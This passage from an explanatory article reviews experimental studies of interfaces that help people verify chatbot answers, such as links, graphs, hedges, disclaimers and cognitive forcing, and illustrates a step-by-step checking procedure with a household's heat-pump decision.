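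How much a question matters to the decision also changes as results come in. At a seasonal performance of 3.0, the pump is a poor buy with or without the gas cooker. If the installer expects 3.6, the cooker matters, because keeping it means paying the gas standing charge of 100. That would halve the yearly saving, and the pump would only just earn back its extra price in 15 years.

### The full check in order

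This procedure is for decisions that can wait. Someone with a sudden, severe headache should call for medical help before checking anything. None of the studies above tested the whole sequence, though several support individual steps.

1. **State the problem again.** In a new conversation, give all the known facts in one message, without the earlier answer or a preferred outcome. Ask the chatbot to list what it had to assume and which other facts would change its recommendation.
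2. **List the steps that the recommendation depends on.** Mark each one as a cited fact, a disputed fact, a calculation, a rule, something measurable or a judgement. The household's list would have about ten lines.
3. **Find the turning points.** For each uncertain figure, work out the value at which the recommendation would reverse. If the pump has to earn back its extra price within 15 years, it needs a seasonal performance of about 3.2.
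4. **Choose the first check.** Estimate p × d × L for each step, subtract the cost, and start with the highest result. Do checks that take only a minute or two straight away.
5. **Check outside the conversation.** Open the source, read the official text, look at the bill or ask the person. Write down what the source says and its date. Don't ask the chatbot whether the source agrees with it until you have read the passage yourself.
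6. **Put the result back into the calculation.** Redo every later step that uses the corrected figure, and look at the turning points again, since a step that didn't matter before may matter now.
7. **Stop when no remaining check is worth its cost.** If a decisive figure is still unknown, treat it as unknown and compare the choices at both ends of its plausible range. If they come out differently, choose the option that is easier to reverse. A household whose boiler still works could keep it for another winter and get a proper survey of the house in the meantime.

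## Interfaces that make checking easier

Those seven steps could take a household a whole evening, much of it spent finding things such as the source behind a claim or the later steps that a figure affects. A chatbot could save some of this effort by displaying its answer differently.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and they propose using this to predict which displays will help. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the AI reached its answer.

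Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through, and without an explanation a person has to take its word or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. Suppose the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and otherwise solves the problem alone. If a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's own accuracy, then:

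accuracy of the pair = a + (1 − a)h

A person who solves 80% of problems alone would reach 82% with a chatbot that is right 10% of the time. Someone who can solve none alone would reach only 95% with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, but would know which 5% of its answers to reject.

A drawn path doesn't answer every question about a maze. If it crosses a wall, there may still be another way through. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each of three exits to tell which is nearest. The heat pump question is also a comparison. The chatbot's table gives the cost of both systems at only one seasonal performance, so it doesn't show whether the boiler would still be cheaper at another.

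### Testing the principle on earlier experiments

Fok and Weld applied their principle to 29 tests from earlier studies, in which people made decisions with advice and an explanation from an AI. They looked for cases where the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Result | Explanation allowed checking | Explanation did not allow checking |
|---|---|---|
| The pair did better than either alone | 5 | 0 |
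| The pair did better, but also did so without the explanation | 0 | 3 |
| The pair did not do better | 0 | 21 |

Most of the explanations in the last column showed which features had influenced the AI, such as the words that made it classify a film review as positive. But an AI can be influenced by sensible features and still be wrong. In some of the tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, no explanation could have enabled a reader to verify the answer.

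The split looks too clean, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published. They also acknowledge that explanations allow checking to different degrees. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a series of five studies, with 731 people, that fits the principle. In these studies, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

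### Reasoning as a graph, a program or separate steps

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a different layout makes mistakes easier to find in short school mathematics problems. In one, the task is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. The answer is 5 feet × 10 feet = 50 square feet.

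Each of 125 university students saw solutions in one of four displays:

- **Plain text** gives the solution as ordinary written steps.
- **Interactive text** reveals one step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back.
- **The program** gives each step as a line of simplified code. The user plays the lines in order and watches the values change.
- **The graph** draws each quantity as a box, with arrows for the calculations that connect them.

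The three interactive displays also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers in view, and gave each quantity its own colour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped build the displays from solutions in an existing collection. Most of these solutions contained a planted error. Students marked each solution as correct or incorrect, and typed the number of the faulty step if they marked it incorrect.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
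|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who marked everything "incorrect" would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups did, so the first column partly measures how suspicious people were. The second column is better evidence, because a student who suspected an error still had to find it among four to seven steps. The study also provides almost no evidence of how often each display makes people reject correct solutions, since each student saw only one correct solution.

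None of the differences in time between individual displays was statistically significant. The paper reports identical test results for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time, which is almost certainly a mistake. The separate comparisons with plain text still favour all three interactive displays, but they don't show whether the benefit came from the graph itself or from the colours and summary. Students were most satisfied with the graph and least satisfied with plain text.

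In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, people were best at finding errors when the steps were in plain text, and much worse with the format they liked most. *HoT* (2025) describes a simpler change, marking the facts in a question and the places where the answer uses them. In a test with 63 students, the marking cut the average time per answer from 62 to 47 seconds, but it also made people more likely to believe the answer. It may have made the answers easier to read without making them as much easier to check.

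The students could have solved these problems themselves using only what was on the screen. A graph of the heat pump calculation would show the household that heat demand affects both fuel bills, while seasonal performance affects only one. That would help the household see why seasonal performance matters more, but the graph would not show whether the value used, 3.0, suits the house.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

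When the evidence is in a document, an interface can show it to the reader. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one with claims in a set of research papers. Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim and its evidence. Relevant claims from the papers appear on green-blue cards if the answer includes them and on red cards if it leaves them out. The red cards could help readers notice omissions, which they often miss, but only when the missing point is in the papers.

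The system makes mistakes of its own. In a test on biomedical abstracts, it recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked.

Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface for another. In the ordinary interface, clicking a sentence brought up the source passage, much as in commercial chatbots. In both tasks, participants had to improve a draft of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They didn't know the papers well, but they were used to reading research, so they weren't typical non-specialists.

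| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 = draft left unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell by more than chance would easily explain. Reliance and confidence did not measurably change.

Time is one likely reason. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and a new question took about 90 seconds to answer on average. More than half of the participants mentioned the time pressure, and one said they relied on the AI more because of it. Others found the screen cluttered. PaperTrail made evidence easier to find, but people still had to read it, learn a new interface and rewrite the draft.

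The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft's wording people left unchanged, which may also have hidden a benefit. Someone who checked every claim and found it correct would count as relying on the AI completely. One participant made no edits but asked questions to verify the answers. The study didn't measure whether the edits removed errors, and with only 26 people it could have missed a modest change in behaviour.

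### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations separately. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer attributed to an invented chatbot called Theta, and half the answers were wrong. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, wrote the answers, and the links came from Perplexity. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves.

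The last column of the table uses the participants' acceptance rates to calculate how many final answers would be right if the chatbot were right 95% of the time:

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes per question | Final answers right | Final answers right with a 95% accurate chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.0 | 44.5% | 65% |
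| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.1 | 47.7% | 75% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.3 | 52.6% | 71% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.4 | 51.5% | 77% |

When people saw only the chatbot's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but added about 20 seconds per question. Links alone gave the best results with an unreliable chatbot, but links and explanations together would do better with a reliable one, since there would be far more right answers to accept.

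Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the chatbot was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Most of them still gave the wrong answer after opening a page that was probably relevant and accurate. Links also led people to rate the chatbot's answers as better justified, including when the answers were wrong.

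Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. This fits Fok and Weld's principle, because a reader can check one part of the text against another without knowing the subject. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

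Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces should highlight contradictions. In the heat pump answer, the interface could show a warning if the table left out the gas standing charge while the text assumed that the household would keep its gas cooker. None of the correct answers in the experiment contained a contradiction, so the results can't show how many good answers people would reject because of a harmless mistake.

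### Highlighting, hedges and disclaimers

An interface can also warn readers that an answer may be wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared two kinds of warning with ordinary advice from GPT-4o. One added a general disclaimer after the answer, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The other highlighted words in red or pink when the model had given them a low probability. A third version withheld the final answer and gave only the argument for it.

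The 400 participants each answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone first, then saw the advice and answered again. The researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. They measured how often people switched to the advice when it was better, and how often they resisted it when it was not. These are the results for the logic questions:

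| Version | Good advice followed | Bad advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting made people reject bad advice more often. They also seemed to follow good advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. If the advice were better than the person's own answer in 95% of such disagreements, then at these rates people would make the right choice 65% of the time with ordinary advice, 53% with highlighting, and 70% with the disclaimer.

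The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved the balance between the two kinds of mistake. It also added little reading time, while highlighting added more and withholding the answer added the most. But the evidence for the improvement is thin, because it barely reached significance in one of many comparisons and did not appear in the bean task. No version significantly changed how many final answers were right. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes, which a test of about ten minutes could not detect.

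All three versions made the advice seem less helpful. Highlighting also made it seem less accurate and left people less confident. According to *SpanUQ* (2026), highlighting may also lead readers to assume that someone has checked the rest of the text. Some methods estimate uncertainty by comparing several answers, so they assign the lowest uncertainty to a mistake that the model repeats every time. If the chatbot always assumed a seasonal performance of 3.0, such a method would leave the most important figure in the table unmarked.

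Marking uncertainty on larger parts of an answer doesn't necessarily help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marked on single words, on relations within the answer and on the answer as a whole. Marking relations lowered people's average confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and marking the whole answer lowered it to 4.09. People were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but the difference was about the same with and without the markings. Readers may also be unsure what a marking means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), several people switched between conflicting interpretations of an AI's confidence during the same conversation.

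A first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", needs no colours or legend. Kim and colleagues note that earlier experiments found some expressions of uncertainty helpful and others not. Readers of hedged explanations gave lower estimates in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment and reported more errors in Park and colleagues' experiment. Neither team measured how much time hedges added or whether people liked them.

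### Making people think before they accept

Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Designers call these cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient in 75% of the pictures and suggested a replacement, with an explanation.

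Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click for it, wait 30 seconds or make their own choice first. The results below, from 199 people, are for choosing the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

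Forcing made people follow fewer wrong suggestions but didn't improve their results overall, so they must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that they chose correctly on about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% when the suggestion appeared immediately. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people responded to right and wrong suggestions at the same rates as before, they would choose correctly about 65% of the time with forcing and 69% without it. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that forcing is most useful when the AI is often wrong or its mistakes are serious.

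People rated the forced versions as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They liked them slightly less, but this difference was not significant.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a test with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

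In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions like those a careful user might ask. They showed 214 people plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

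According to the paper's summary, the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. It did better than the what-if question, but not significantly better than no question. In an analysis that accounted for differences between people and tasks, the group that answered it gave less accurate feedback than the group with no question. The results therefore don't show that either question helps. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although over-reliance was highest among those who answered it. The questions didn't measurably increase the overall mental effort of the tasks.

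Forcing also requires people to have some relevant knowledge. People who saw no suggestion chose the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, so those who paused had some knowledge to use. A household that has to guess a heat pump's seasonal performance before seeing the chatbot's figure knows very little that would help. It would do better to write down something it can know, such as last year's gas use, and compare that with the chatbot's estimate.

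### What chatbots offer in late 2026

The main consumer chatbots already have features that could help people check an answer. They show summaries of their reasoning and link to web pages when they have searched. Their research modes read many pages and write a long report with citations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT also display a general notice that they can make mistakes, and OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

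Of the features tested in these experiments, links have the strongest evidence, but they help only if people open them and the pages support the claims. Kim and colleagues used links to real, relevant pages, whereas most of the real citations in *OpenBioRQ* did not fully support the claim. Links that open at the exact passage make it easier to check whether a source supports a claim, and the ordinary interface in the PaperTrail study already had them.

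There is less evidence that reasoning summaries help people check answers. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read a summary accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer. The household can recalculate the figures in the table of costs, but a summary such as "comparing running costs" contains no figures to check. The results with graphs and interactive steps suggest that a better layout could help with arithmetic, but those studies used much simpler problems than people often bring to a chatbot.

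A research report gives the reader more sources but also more claims to check. The NASA participants ran short of time with a 300-word draft and four papers, and a report can be many times longer. If the evidence for the decisive figure is on page nine, the household may never reach it.

General notices resemble the disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested, except that users see them every day. Bo and colleagues suggest showing a warning only where errors are especially likely. Break reminders are meant to protect users' wellbeing, and none of these experiments tested whether a pause leads people to check an answer.

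### Conversations of many turns

Nearly all of these experiments gave people a fixed answer to a single question. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question, but their chatbot, Theta, never replied. PaperTrail allowed a conversation, but people sent only about four messages per task. *AI Watchdog* found no test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations.

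Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which 16 people talked freely with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) while answering factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and in nine of those the participant agreed with it in the end. Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested prompts, such as asking the chatbot to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. The study is too small to measure how much the suggested prompts or checking sources helped.

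In a long inquiry, users can also lose track of earlier assumptions. The household might accept a seasonal performance of 3.0 in its second message and still be relying on it in its twentieth, after the figure has scrolled off the screen. An interface could keep a list of assumptions in view and let the user edit them. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which breaking a data analysis into editable goals and assumptions made it easier for people to verify and steer the work. With such a list, the household could change 3.0 to 3.6 and see the payback period fall from 45 years to seven and a half. It would still have to ask an installer which figure is right for the house.
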